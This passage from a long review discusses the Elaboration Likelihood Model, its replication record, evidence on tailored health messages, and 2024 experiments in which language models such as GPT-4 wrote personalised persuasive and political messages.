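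A defender of the model could still blame such a result on a weak manipulation of relevance. Researchers can make this explanation less plausible by asking participants whether they expected the change to affect them, as the exam experiment did, and by confirming that the strong and weak arguments produce different thoughts in the new sample. If both checks succeed and the gap still doesn't widen, the natural conclusion is that relevance did not increase scrutiny.

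There is a separate problem for anyone who has to write a message. The definition identifies strong arguments by testing them and does not explain what makes them strong. *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* argues, partly on the basis of an experiment, that the usual materials mix up two properties, argument strength and argument valence. The paper draws on Fishbein and Ajzen's theory of attitudes, which in its simplest form is:

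$$A = \sum_i b_i e_i$$

Here A is the attitude, b is how firmly a person believes that the thing has a certain attribute, and e is how good or bad the person considers that attribute. An argument can fail because readers don't believe it or because they don't care about the attribute it describes. The 1983 claim that the razor came in various colours was believable, but few people choose a razor by its colour.

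This matters for tailoring, which can change how much the reader cares about the attribute. The paragraph about placements could persuade the nursing student more than a law student even if both read it equally carefully.

### Can the model explain any result?

Because the third postulate lets one variable play several roles, the professor's signature on the tuition letter could raise support, lower it or leave it unchanged. Critics object that a theory this flexible can explain any result after the fact.

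The objection is fair when an experiment uses only one letter. With both a strong and a weak letter, researchers can use the argument-quality test to distinguish the effect of a cue from that of closer reading. The model also predicts that a cue with no bearing on the merits will not become more influential as people scrutinise the arguments more. If readers start out paying little attention and have no reason to be biased, it predicts that making the issue relevant will not narrow the difference in persuasiveness between strong and weak arguments.

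*Hedonic vs. epistemic goals in processing persuasive communications* found signs that people looking for enjoyment rather than knowledge thought more when relevance was low. The paper's explanation is that people seeking enjoyment often want to escape from themselves, so a message about their own lives is unwelcome. The Elaboration Likelihood Model can accommodate this because, under its second postulate, elaboration depends on the person and the situation, but each condition added after the fact makes the theory a little harder to test.

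### What rival theories predict about relevance

Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model makes nearly the same prediction. Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015) describe people as relying on learned shortcuts unless they have both the motivation and the ability to think carefully. Careful thinking takes more effort but usually gives people more confidence in their judgment. Personal relevance should therefore make people scrutinize the arguments more.

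The theories differ more over what happens to cues when people think carefully. In the heuristic-systematic model, shortcuts and careful thinking can work at the same time, and their effects can add up, interact or weaken each other. A student who reads every line of the tuition letter may still give the professor's signature some weight. Under the Elaboration Likelihood Model, the signature should lose influence as a cue, although it could still affect her in another role.

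Chaiken's theory also suggests why outcome relevance might have a less reliable effect on weak arguments than on strong ones. Johnson and Eagly had to remove four of 17 weak-argument results before the rest agreed with one another, but only one of 18 strong-argument results. They suggested that people who read bad arguments closely may not become confident enough to decide either way, so they wait for better information. Resistance over values is also less surprising under this theory, which allows that people may think carefully to defend what they already believe.

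Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) proposed a more radical alternative, the unimodel, which treats cues and arguments as two sorts of evidence from which people draw conclusions in the same way. In their view, relevance makes people more willing to work through difficult evidence of either sort. In the exam experiment, the source was a brief label and the arguments filled a recording, so relevance would favour the arguments simply because they took more work to process. If the information about the source is long and complicated, relevance should make the source matter more, and Kruglanski and Thompson reported experiments in which it did.

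Defenders of the Elaboration Likelihood Model can answer that a detailed account of an expert's record counts as an argument under their broad definition, because it helps readers judge the proposal. The dispute makes little practical difference for the tuition letter, because all three theories predict that a student with something at stake will think harder about a page of arguments. A wider gap between the effects of the strong and weak letters would therefore not show which theory is right.

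### The replication record

The most awkward finding in Johnson and Eagly's 1989 meta-analysis was about who had run the experiments. They divided the outcome-relevant studies into those by Petty, Cacioppo and their associates, whom they called the Ohio State researchers for convenience, and those by everyone else.

| Research group | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
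| Ohio State researchers | 0.56 | −0.58 | 1.14 |
| Other researchers | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

The predicted effect was large in the Ohio State researchers' studies and close to zero in other researchers' studies. Student raters saw about the same difference between strong and weak arguments in both groups of studies, so better arguments don't seem to explain the gap. The Ohio State researchers may have been better at making the issue feel relevant, but 40 per cent of the studies lacked a suitable check on this. They may also have left weaker results unpublished.

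Small samples make that last possibility more serious. The median outcome-relevant study contributed 80 people to the meta-analysis. With 80 people divided equally among four groups, the contrast has a standard error of about 0.45 standard deviations, so it has to reach about 0.9 to be statistically significant. If journals mainly published significant results, the published average would be too high even if the effect were real.

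Johnson and Eagly warned that they had not set out to test the Elaboration Likelihood Model, which would have meant measuring the effect of argument quality at each level of involvement. Their caution is fair for the separate effects, but the difference between those effects is the same under either method, so that test would probably have shown a similar divide.

A later meta-analysis is more favourable to the theory. Carpenter (2015), in *A Meta-Analysis of the ELM's Argument Quality × Processing Type Predictions*, combined 134 effects and found that argument quality mattered more when people were in a position to think carefully. This supports the argument-quality test in general, but it is less direct evidence about relevance, because researchers also vary how carefully people think in other ways, such as by distracting them.

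Few researchers have fully repeated any of the original relevance experiments. In 1990, Cole and colleagues closely repeated the razor experiment with slightly different products and found little or no support for the model. Kerr, Schultz and colleagues repeated the razor experiment in *Does Traditional Advertising Theory Apply to the Digital World?* (2015), with 218 students in Australia, 315 in the United Kingdom and 140 in the United States. They reproduced three of the 27 findings they tested.

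The Australian and American results are hard to interpret, because students there found the strong arguments no more persuasive than the weak ones. Without that difference, the argument-quality test cannot detect thinking. Kerr and colleagues had dropped some of the original claims, including the one about floating in water, because they no longer seemed relevant or persuasive, even though weak arguments are supposed to be unpersuasive. The replacements came from razor manufacturers' websites, and a panel of experts matched them to the originals. Relevance was also a problem, because only half of the Australians in the high-relevance condition remembered that they would be choosing a razor, compared with 93 per cent in 1983.

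The British result is more damaging to the original finding. The strong arguments seemed more persuasive than the weak ones, and 70 per cent of the high-relevance group remembered the razor, yet argument quality affected attitudes more when relevance was low. The published statistics imply that the attitude gap between strong and weak arguments was roughly 0.8 points at low relevance and 0.2 at high relevance. The difference between those gaps is about −0.6, with a margin of error of about 0.7, a range that includes zero but is far below the original study's 2.3 points.

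Petty and colleagues argued in 1987 that failed replications probably left out or changed critical features of the original. This is a good explanation for the Australian and American results but a weaker one for the British result. Kerr and colleagues suggest that consumers think differently in a digital world. However, their students read advertisements in booklets, much as the students in 1983 did, so the experiment gives little reason to attribute the results to digital media.

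No one appears to have run a large replication of the exam experiment across several laboratories by 2026, although many later studies borrowed its topic and so partly repeated it. The best-known replication dispute is about need for cognition, a personality trait that describes how much people enjoy thinking. In 1983, Cacioppo, Petty and Morris reported that argument quality mattered more to people high in this trait. Many Labs 3, which repeated several psychology experiments at many universities, tested this finding with 2,365 participants. According to FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in a public catalogue of replications, participants found strong arguments more compelling than weak ones, but the trait made no reliable difference to the size of the gap.

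Petty and Cacioppo pointed to possible flaws in the Many Labs 3 procedure, and Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) tested some of them. Their revised procedure produced the original pattern, while the Many Labs 3 procedure did not. *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* (Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues, 2017) then reported a test of both procedures at nine sites with 1,219 people. The revised procedure again produced the predicted pattern, but the effect was much smaller than Luttrell and colleagues had found. Ebersole and colleagues also could not confirm that the revised procedure worked better than the Many Labs 3 procedure.

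These experiments tested need for cognition, not relevance. Need for cognition is a trait that may be correlated with other differences between people, whereas an experimenter can assign relevance at random. But the experiments do give a realistic idea of how small an effect on scrutiny can be. The trait's interaction with argument quality at the nine sites had an f² of 0.025, so it explained about 2.4 per cent of the variation in attitudes that the other factors had left unexplained. If relevance had an effect of that size, an experiment would need about 310 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, nearly four times the median sample size in the outcome-relevant studies of 1989.

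## From relevant issues to tailored messages, 1989 to 2022

In the exam and razor experiments, Petty and colleagues varied how much participants had at stake while keeping the arguments the same. When a university tailors its tuition letter, it changes the text, but the reader has no more at stake than before. Researchers who cite the Elaboration Likelihood Model in favour of tailoring are therefore reasoning by analogy that if people think harder about an issue that affects them, they should also think harder about a message that seems meant for them.

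Health researchers used this analogy long before language models could write letters. *Clarifying the Concepts of Personalization and Tailoring of eHealth Technologies*, a study of terminology in digital health, describes the usual reasoning that people engage more with information they perceive as relevant and so change their behaviour more. AI research has adopted this reasoning. For example, *Disseminating Health Prevention Programs Using AI-Crafted, Culturally Tailored Ads* predicted that tailored advertisements would raise relevance, elaboration, liking and intentions.

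### What else changes with the message

Suppose the university sends some nursing students a letter about clinical placements and others the standard letter, and the first group ends up more favourable to the rise. Greater relevance could explain the difference, but so could several other features of the tailored letter. It contains facts that the standard letter lacks. A student who learns from it that the rise will shorten her wait for a placement has a new reason to support the rise, even if she read no more carefully than she would have read the standard letter. The placement argument may also be stronger for her than anything in the standard letter.

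She may like the letter more because somebody seems to have put effort into it, or dislike it because the university has evidently looked up her loan. She may also find the tailored letter easier to follow because she uses words like "bursary" and "placement" every week. In the model's terms, this familiarity improves her ability to think about the message, so she may think about it more without being more motivated to.

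Assigning students to letters at random doesn't solve the problem, because the letters still differ in all these ways.

One remedy is to keep the arguments identical and change only what surrounds them, such as the greeting or the setting of an example. Another is to give each version to both kinds of reader. Suppose nursing and law students each receive either a letter about placements or one about the library, so that each letter matches one group and not the other. If the placement letter is better written, it will do better with both groups, and this advantage cancels out when researchers compare matched with mismatched readers.

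The second design doesn't separate relevance from argument strength, because placements may still be a better argument for nurses than for lawyers. It also compares a matched letter with a mismatched one, whereas the university would otherwise send a generic letter.

### Personalization, feedback and content matching

"Tailoring" covers several techniques that may work in different ways. In *Understanding tailoring in communicating about health*, Hawkins, Kreuter and colleagues (2008) reviewed more than 100 studies and sorted the techniques into three strategies.

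| Strategy | What the writer does | Example in the tuition letter |
|---|---|---|
| Personalization | Signals that the message is meant for this reader | Greets the student by name |
| Feedback | Tells the reader something about herself | Compares her debt with that of other nursing students |
| Content matching | Selects information that bears on this reader's beliefs, needs or skills | Explains the bursary because she said she was worried about the cost |

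Personalization has three common forms. A writer can identify the reader, usually by name, tell her that the message was made especially for her, or put the information in a setting that means something to her. Hawkins and colleagues call the third form contextualization. Describing the effects of the fee rise through a week on a hospital ward would be an example. A writer can also give feedback by describing the reader, comparing her with other people or judging her situation.

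One message can use all three strategies. CDC's *Understanding the utility and application of tailoring messages about health* (2009), a summary of the framework by the US public health agency, gives the example of a message to an inactive parent of two young children. It tells the parent that they exercise less than the Surgeon General recommends. It reminds them that they want to be a better role model but are short of time and afraid of injury, then lists ways to deal with those two problems.

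Hawkins and colleagues also distinguished the goal of changing how people process a message, for instance by getting their attention, from the goal of changing the beliefs and skills that determine what they do. They suggested that personalization mostly serves the first goal, while feedback and content matching have more to do with the second. If so, the Elaboration Likelihood Model's prediction about relevance applies most directly to personalization. The parent who receives a list of ten-minute exercises may benefit because it solves a problem, however much they think about it.

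A language model given a student's profile and an instruction to write to her may use all three strategies in one paragraph. If such a letter persuades more than a generic one, researchers cannot tell which strategy was responsible.

### How much tailoring helped in health campaigns

Before language models, health researchers usually tailored messages by computer. People filled in a questionnaire, and a program assembled a leaflet or letter from prewritten passages according to their answers. *How effective is tailored print communication?* (Skinner, Campbell and colleagues, 1999) reviewed the early studies. People were more likely to read and remember tailored print than similar untailored print, and to see it as relevant or credible. In six of the eight direct comparisons, tailored print also changed behaviour more.

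The larger meta-analysis by Noar and colleagues (2007), *Does tailoring matter?*, combined 57 studies of printed materials with 58,454 participants. The average correlation between tailoring and health behaviour was 0.074, equivalent to a difference of about 0.15 standard deviations. If half of all participants changed their behaviour, this would mean that about 54 per cent of those with tailored materials did so and 46 per cent of the others. Later trials of web-based programmes suggest an advantage of about the same size.

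That effect is useful in a campaign that reaches a million people but hard to detect in a small experiment. Researchers would need about 1,400 participants for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations between two equal groups. They would need well over 5,000 to detect a difference of the same size in how much argument quality affects each group.

The effect also varied a good deal, depending on what Noar and colleagues' studies compared tailoring with, which behaviour they tried to change, how many times they contacted people and which characteristics they tailored to. Because the studies measured behaviour, they are evidence on whether tailoring works, but they don't show whether it works by making people think.

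### Better thoughts or more thoughts

Kreuter, Bull and colleagues (1999), in *Understanding How People Process Health Information*, came closer to addressing whether personal relevance makes people think harder. They randomly assigned 198 overweight adults to receive individually tailored weight-loss material, an ordinary American Heart Association brochure, or the brochure's content formatted to look like the tailored material. The third version let the researchers separate the effect of tailoring from that of a more personal-looking page.

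People who received the tailored material had more positive thoughts about it than the other two groups did. They also made more positive connections to their own lives and had more positive thoughts about what they intended to do. Kreuter and colleagues concluded that tailoring makes people more likely to consider health information thoughtfully.

However, Updegraff, Sherman and colleagues (2007), in *The effects of message quality and congruency*, pointed out that the tailored materials had not increased the total number of thoughts. Readers had thought more favourably about them, but not necessarily more deeply. This seriously weakens the case for elaboration, because people would also list more positive thoughts if they merely liked the tailored material, or if they gave the same amount of thought to better advice. A total count is a crude measure, since someone could consider the arguments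 more carefully and still list the same number of thoughts, but the result gives no positive evidence that readers did so.

Oenema and colleagues studied how people perceive tailored advice, the step before thinking it through. They gave adults in the Netherlands digital nutrition advice and cited the Elaboration Likelihood Model as the reason for expecting tailored advice to work better. According to *Disseminating Health Prevention Programs*, the effect of tailoring on what people intended to eat was mediated by how personally relevant, individual and interesting they found the advice. This means that tailoring raised these ratings, people with higher ratings had stronger intentions, and the ratings statistically accounted for at least part of the effect of tailoring.

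This is good support for Claim 1, that tailoring raises perceived relevance, but weaker support for the idea that relevance then caused the persuasion. Researchers can randomly assign who gets tailored advice but not who finds it relevant, and people who have already decided to eat more vegetables may rate the advice as more relevant for that reason. None of the three perceptions measures thinking either, because a reader can find a letter personal and interesting and still accept its claims without examining them.

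Other attempts to find the mechanism were less successful. Updegraff and colleagues describe several studies by Williams-Piehota and colleagues, who matched health messages to people's ways of thinking and coping. The matched messages changed what people did later, but had no significant effect on their immediate impressions of the message, feelings or intentions. If relevance worked by making a message more engaging at the time of reading, we would expect those ratings to show some effect.

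### Actual and perceived tailoring

People can be wrong about whether a message was tailored to them. The university could print "written especially for you" on an identical letter to every student. It could also choose different arguments for each student without saying so, and the nursing student might assume that everyone received the same letter because she sees only her own. *Clarifying the Concepts* similarly distinguishes telling users that information is relevant to them from giving them relevant information, such as explaining the importance of fruit only to people who report eating none.

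A generic letter can also happen to suit a particular reader. According to *Tailored and targeted health communication*, a review of strategies for making health information relevant, untailored messages that fit an individual well have effects similar to those of tailored ones. On this view, tailoring works by giving more people a message that fits them. Its measured benefit therefore depends on the generic message it is compared with. If most students worry about the same thing and the standard letter addresses it, tailoring adds little.

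In the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a message's relevance can motivate people to read more closely only if they notice it. A tailored message could still persuade people by giving them better reasons, even if they don't notice the match. Researchers who want to attribute a message's effect to relevance therefore need to ask readers how relevant it seemed, not just record what the computer put into it.

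The appearance of tailoring may not be enough either. Kreuter and colleagues' third group read standard content formatted to look like the tailored material, and they had fewer positive thoughts than people who read tailored content. But a similar layout is a weaker signal than a name or an explicit claim of customization, so this result doesn't show that such claims would fail.

### Testing self-reference with strong and weak arguments

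If tailoring raises elaboration, it should widen the gap in persuasion between strong and weak arguments, as a nearby date did in the exam experiment. Consumer researchers Robert Burnkrant and Rao Unnava were the first to try something like tailoring. In 1989, they changed a message's wording so that people would relate it to themselves. In the tuition letter, this might mean replacing "students wait months for a placement" with "think of how long you waited for your placement".

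When the style encouraged self-reference, argument strength had more effect on people's attitudes and on the thoughts they listed, and people remembered more of the message. This is fairly direct evidence that wording alone can increase scrutiny, but less direct evidence for tailoring, since the researchers didn't need to know anything about the individual reader. A university could put "you" and "your placement" into a standard letter to all its nursing students, so a tailored letter would have to work better than that one to justify using extra information about each student.

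The benefit also seems to have a limit. Burnkrant and Unnava (1995), in *Effects of Self-Referencing on Persuasion*, again found that self-reference increased elaboration and could make strong arguments more persuasive. But when something else already encouraged people to think, adding self-reference helped less or even reduced persuasion. They explained this with a two-factor theory. Such theories hold that extra thinking first brings out the merits of a good case, but that tedium or objections later outweigh them. Psychologists have also used these theories to explain why advertisements become less effective with repetition.

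*Moderators of the Impact of Self-Reference on Persuasion* reports a similar rise and fall. The researchers varied self-reference through the wording of advertisements and the viewpoint of the photographs. A moderate amount of self-reference made the advertisements more persuasive, and an extreme amount made them less so. Both effects appeared only among people highly motivated to attend to the advertisement.

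That last result fits poorly with the usual account of relevance, on which a personal touch should help most when people would otherwise pay little attention. One explanation is that people have to read an advertisement with some care before they notice that it concerns them. The nursing student who deletes the university's email after seeing the subject line will never reach the paragraph about placements. If so, tailoring is most likely to help with readers who are attentive enough to notice it but not yet thinking as hard as they can.

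### Testing matched messages

In 2005, Christian Wheeler, Richard Petty and George Bizer applied the test to people's self-images. They wrote advertisements for a video recorder in two styles. One promised that the buyer would be the life of the party, to suit people who saw themselves as extraverts. The other promised a cinema without the crowds, to suit those who saw themselves as introverts. Argument quality mattered more when the style matched the reader's self-image. This is closer to tailoring than general self-reference is, because the researchers had to know something about a reader to tell which style would match.

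Updegraff and colleagues used health messages and measured behaviour as well. They studied 136 undergraduates who did not floss every day. A questionnaire measured whether each student was motivated more by approaching good outcomes or by avoiding bad ones. The students then read an article that emphasized either the benefits of flossing or the dangers of not flossing. The benefits article counted as a match for students who mainly approached good outcomes, and the dangers article for those who mainly avoided bad ones.

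The researchers had first asked 17 other students to rate 15 possible arguments. One strong argument, which scored 8.59 out of 9, was that flossing removes bacteria that can damage the gums. A weak one, which scored 1.59, was that people found flossing helped them develop dexterity in their fingers. Each article used either three strong arguments or three weak ones.

The students immediately rated the article and their attitude to flossing, took home seven flosses, and reported a week later how much they had flossed. The table gives the estimated averages.

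| Outcome | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of article, matched | 7.41 | 6.77 | 0.64 |
| Rating of article, mismatched | 7.09 | 7.02 | 0.07 |
| Attitude to flossing, matched | 5.37 | 5.01 | 0.36 |
| Attitude to flossing, mismatched | 5.06 | 5.20 | −0.14 |
| Flossing in the next week, matched | 3.72 | 3.45 | 0.27 |
| Flossing in the next week, mismatched | 3.30 | 4.48 | −1.18 |

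As predicted, readers of matched articles distinguished between strong and weak arguments in their article ratings, while readers of mismatched articles rated both about the same. Matching hardly changed the average rating across the strong and weak versions (7.09 against 7.06).

Attitudes to flossing showed a similar but less convincing pattern, since even among matched readers the gap between strong and weak arguments was only marginally significant. For both outcomes, the difference in this gap between matched and other readers was significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.04). A one-sided test is defensible because Updegraff and colleagues had predicted the direction in advance, but the usual two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.08. With about 30 people in each group, the estimates are imprecise.

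The flossing results are harder to reconcile with the theory. The contrast is positive and significant by the same one-sided test, but it comes almost entirely from the mismatched readers, who flossed more after weak arguments than after strong ones. Argument strength made little difference to matched readers. Updegraff and colleagues suggest that the anecdotes in the weak articles may have been easier to absorb than the statistics in the strong ones, or may have given the impression that other people flossed. Either explanation is possible, but a contrast that is positive because mismatched readers acted on weak arguments is poor evidence that matched readers thought harder.

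As in the exam experiment, students might also have preferred the strong articles simply because they looked scientific. Those articles cited a randomized study, while the weak ones quoted satisfied flossers.

### When matching makes weak arguments less persuasive

When researchers change the message, the gap could also widen without people thinking any harder. A match may make the reader care more about the benefits that the message describes. By Fishbein and Ajzen's equation for attitudes, this would give a strong argument a large boost and an argument about nimble fingers almost none.

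If this explanation is right and a match only makes benefits more attractive, it should never make a weak argument less persuasive than the same argument in a mismatched message. Closer scrutiny can, because the reader notices the argument's flaws. A loss for weak arguments is therefore more informative than a gain for strong ones about whether a match makes people think harder.

Wheeler and colleagues reported such a loss. In the flossing experiment, matching lowered the rating of the weak article from 7.02 to 6.77, but neither this drop (p = 0.21) nor the gain for strong arguments was statistically significant. The data are better evidence that matching changed the effect of argument quality than that it backfired.

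Matching a message to its reader should make weak arguments less persuasive only under two conditions. The reader must have room to think harder, since someone already thinking hard would have seen the flaw anyway. The match must also lead her to examine the argument rather than reassure her that the writer is on her side. Suppose the tuition letter's weak point about fees at the university down the road becomes "nursing students down the road pay more". A nursing student who would have skimmed past the standard wording may now wonder whether those students get more placements for their money.

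### Four things a match can do

Teeny and colleagues set out to explain why matching a message to its reader sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. They apply the Elaboration Likelihood Model's third postulate, that one variable can play several roles, to this match. A match can act as a cue or an argument, bias the reader's thinking, or prompt the reader to think more.

As a cue, the match persuades people who are giving the message little thought. The student sees her course in the first line, feels good about the letter and agrees. The match can also serve as an argument. If the rise will pay for supervisors on her own placement, that connection to her life is a reason to support it, which she may weigh carefully.

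When a person is already thinking hard, a match can bias her thoughts. The student who sees herself as a future nurse may look for merits in a plan meant to help nurses. A match can also bias her against the message. Updegraff and colleagues note that tailored health messages may be counterproductive when people find them especially threatening, and a letter that dwells on the student's debt could have this effect. Finally, when nothing else has determined how much she will think, a match can prompt her to read the arguments more closely.

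The table shows what each role would do to persuasion, compared with a message that has the same arguments and no match.

| Role of the match | Amount of thinking | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue | Low | More persuasive | More persuasive |
| Argument in favour | High | More persuasive | More persuasive |
| Favourable bias | High | More persuasive | More persuasive |
| Spur to thinking | Rises from a moderate level | More persuasive | Less persuasive |

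All four roles predict more persuasion when the arguments are strong, but only the role of prompting more thought predicts less persuasion when they are weak. To tell the other three apart, researchers would need further evidence, such as listed thoughts or a later check on whether the attitude lasted.

Like the original theory, the framework can accommodate almost any result unless researchers commit themselves to a role in advance.

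### Matched, mismatched and generic messages

Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer, Madzelan and colleagues (2022), in *Appealing to motivation to change attitudes, intentions, and behavior*, analysed 702 experimental tests of messages matched to people's motivations, such as their goals and values. Matching to motivations is narrower than tailoring in general, which may also use a person's age or place of residence. Such research generally finds that matched messages are more persuasive, but studies differ in what they compare them with.

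Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025), in *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?*, argue that studies commonly confuse the benefit of matching with the harm of mismatching. If a liberal reader finds an appeal to liberal values more convincing than an appeal to conservative ones, the liberal appeal may have attracted her or the conservative one may have put her off. In two experiments with American adults, they showed that a mismatched message can reduce persuasion.

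Suppose, for example, that nursing students' average support for the tuition rise is 5.0 after the generic letter, 5.2 after a matched letter and 4.5 after a mismatched one. An experiment comparing the matched and mismatched letters would find an advantage of 0.7 for the matched letter. But the matched letter raises support by only 0.2 over the generic letter, which the university would otherwise send.

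It gains even that only if it identifies each student's concerns correctly. If a share m of the students receive a mismatched letter by mistake, the average gain over the generic letter is:

$$0.2(1 - m) - 0.5m = 0.2 - 0.7m$$

The gain disappears when the university misjudges about 29 per cent of its students (m ≈ 0.29). Above that, it would do better to send everyone the same letter.

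## Do tailored messages written by language models persuade more? Tests from 2024

In 2024, three groups of researchers published experiments in which a language model wrote single messages for particular kinds of reader. Two groups reported that tailoring helped, and one found no reliable gain. These results conflict less than they seem to. The two groups that reported gains mostly compared messages that matched the reader with messages that didn't, and asked people to rate them. The third group compared tailored messages with a good generic one and measured people's opinions on the issue.

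### Messages matched to personality and values

Matz and colleagues ran seven sub-studies with 1,788 participants in all. Most used the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The researchers used short prompts. For example, they asked GPT-3 to write one iPhone advertisement for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet".

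In the first sub-study, 120 people compared such pairs on an 11-point scale and filled in a personality questionnaire. Preference shifted towards the extravert version by 0.40 standard deviations for each additional standard deviation of extraversion. The shift was 0.36 for openness and 0.29 for conscientiousness, while agreeableness made no reliable difference. A repeat with 471 people found the same pattern with smaller effects, between 0.16 and 0.29.

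Matz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the benefit of a match from the harm of a mismatch, because these comparisons used mismatched messages. Preferring one advertisement to another is also different from changing an attitude, since someone can prefer one iPhone advertisement without thinking any better of the iPhone.

The researchers also matched speeches on climate action to moral values. Readers who put more weight on loyalty, fairness or authority gave more points to the speech that appealed to that value, but there was no such effect for care or purity. Matching messages about exercise to whether people focus on achieving good outcomes or preventing bad ones had a small effect that was not statistically significant.

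In a preregistered sub-study, 320 people each saw only one iPhone advertisement and one climate speech. Matching raised ratings of the advertisement (standardised effect 0.25) and the speech (0.23), but had no significant effect on how much people said they would spend on the phone or donate to the politician.

Only the last sub-study included a generic message. The researchers invited back people whose personalities they had already measured, and ChatGPT wrote advertisements for a weekend in Rome and a pair of Nike sneakers based on each person's most distinctive trait. The 297 participants rated their personalised advertisements and a generic one for each product. Among the first advertisements people saw, the personalised one for Rome scored 0.43 points higher than the generic one on a seven-point scale, and people said they would pay $117 more for the trip. For the sneakers, the differences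 of 0.17 points and $5 were not significant.

The Rome result is the paper's best evidence that tailoring can beat a generic message, though the advertisements differed in more than their fit to the reader. The generic example that Matz and colleagues print has about 70 words, while the three personalised examples have about 95 to 120. The version for extraverts also promises nightlife and new friends, which the generic one leaves out. A reader could have preferred it because it was longer or gave a better reason to go, without reading it more carefully.

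### Political advertisements matched to openness

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, studied one trait, openness to experience, in four studies with 2,851 people in the United Kingdom. (Microtargeting is the usual word in politics for tailoring messages to individuals or small groups.) Each participant rated the persuasiveness of ten political advertisements on a five-point scale. An algorithm scored each advertisement by how well its text should appeal to open people, and the researchers calculated how far reader i was from advertisement j:

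$$\text{Mismatch}_{ij} = |z(\text{openness of reader}_i) - z(\text{openness of advertisement}_j)|$$

Here z expresses each score as a number of standard deviations from the average. If tailoring works, ratings should fall as the mismatch grows.

In the first two studies, which used real Facebook advertisements, ratings fell by 0.07 and 0.08 for each standard deviation of mismatch. Those advertisements differed in subject as well as style, so a reader's openness may partly have been a proxy for agreement with the cause. The other two studies reduced this problem by having a language model write a high-openness and a low-openness version of each advertisement, and randomly choosing which version each participant saw. Ratings then fell by 0.01 with GPT-3, just short of statistical significance, and by 0.03 with ChatGPT.

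Simchon and colleagues call their effects "rather small" but argue that they could matter in a close election. In their simulation, removing a typical mismatch for 100,000 people would lift 2,490 of them above the midpoint of the persuasiveness scale. Those people would rate an advertisement as persuasive, but the simulation does not measure whether they would change their votes. To defend their use of ratings, Simchon and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which rated persuasiveness correlated with attitudes or intentions at 0.41. That correlation leaves about 83 per cent of the variation unexplained, so ratings could easily rise slightly without people changing their minds.

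Knowing that a message is tailored seems to make little difference to these effects. Matz and colleagues told some participants that an AI had written the iPhone advertisements for different personalities, and found no detectable change in the matching effects. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested pop-up warnings on political advertisements in three studies and found that the warnings did not eliminate the persuasive advantage of microtargeting (*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*).

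### A strong generic message as the comparison

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) reports the largest of the 2024 experiments. Hackenburg and Margetts recruited 8,587 Americans and collected ten facts about each, including age, gender, education, religion, occupation and party. GPT-4 then wrote an argument of about 200 words for a position on one of four issues. Afterwards, participants answered five questions about how far they supported that position.

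Participants were randomly assigned to one of four groups. About 64 per cent read a message based on one to nine true facts about them, 10 per cent read a message based on false facts, 16 per cent read a generic message that GPT-4 had written to be as persuasive as possible, and 10 per cent read nothing. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message added to support, compared with reading nothing.

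| Issue | Accurately tailored | Generic | Falsely tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 11.9 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.1 |

On China and NATO, the generic message was significantly more persuasive than the tailored one. On renewable energy, no message had a detectable effect, perhaps because support was already very high. Across the four issues, tailored messages were 1.4 points less persuasive than generic ones, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.23). The published figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly −3.6 to +0.8 points, so a small benefit of tailoring is possible, but a large one is unlikely for messages of this kind.

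Giving GPT-4 more facts did not reliably help either. Each additional fact added an estimated 0.13 points (p = 0.20), and no fact worked better than the others. Tailored messages persuaded people aged 46 or over more than younger people, but this was the only significant difference in six such comparisons, so it may be due to chance.

The estimated effect of tailoring in Hackenburg and Margetts's study depends on the comparison. Accurately tailored messages were an estimated 1.7 points more persuasive than falsely tailored ones, though this difference was not significant, and they appeared slightly less persuasive than generic messages. The clearest difference in the averages was that falsely tailored messages were half as persuasive as generic ones (p = 0.016), as one would expect if a mismatch puts readers off.

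This experiment tests tailoring better than it tests the Elaboration Likelihood Model. Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 not to mention the reader's details or make the tailoring obvious, because voters dislike microtargeting and real campaigns often hide it. Most participants hardly noticed the tailoring, so it had little chance of making them read more closely. When asked whom the message would persuade most, people who read accurately tailored messages were only 4.3 percentage points more likely than those who read generic ones to choose someone "somewhat similar" to themselves. Most people in every group thought their message would suit readers both like and unlike them.

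Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the most persuasive argument for a policy may depend little on who is reading. They also consider that GPT-4 may have been wrong about what members of a group believe, or may have reduced a varied group to one typical opinion. In either of these last two cases, a message based on accurate facts about a reader, such as her party, could still have matched her views poorly.

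### The exchange of letters

Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz responded in a letter arguing that researchers should ask when, not whether, generative AI can improve personalised persuasion. According to Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, the letter also argued that GPT-4 had not personalised the messages enough and that "simple sociodemographics" were the wrong facts to use. Teeny and Matz preferred "rich psychological characteristics" and were not surprised by the lack of an effect.

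Hackenburg and Margetts agreed with the first argument and cited their own data showing that readers noticed the tailoring only slightly. They found the second puzzling, and replied that party, race, age and gender have a large influence on political attitudes and are the facts that campaigns actually hold about voters. They also denied concluding that personalisation doesn't work, since they had described their result as a lower bound on what such models might achieve.

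In their reply, they also emphasised measurement. They had compared opinions across randomly assigned groups in a large sample, which several of the studies Teeny and Matz cited had not done. The table shows how the 2024 experiments differed.

| | Matz and colleagues | Simchon and colleagues | Hackenburg and Margetts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,788 | 2,851 | 8,587 |
| Facts about the reader | Personality, moral values, motivation | Openness | Ten demographic and political facts |
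| Main comparison | Mismatched message (generic for 297 people) | Mismatched message | Generic message |
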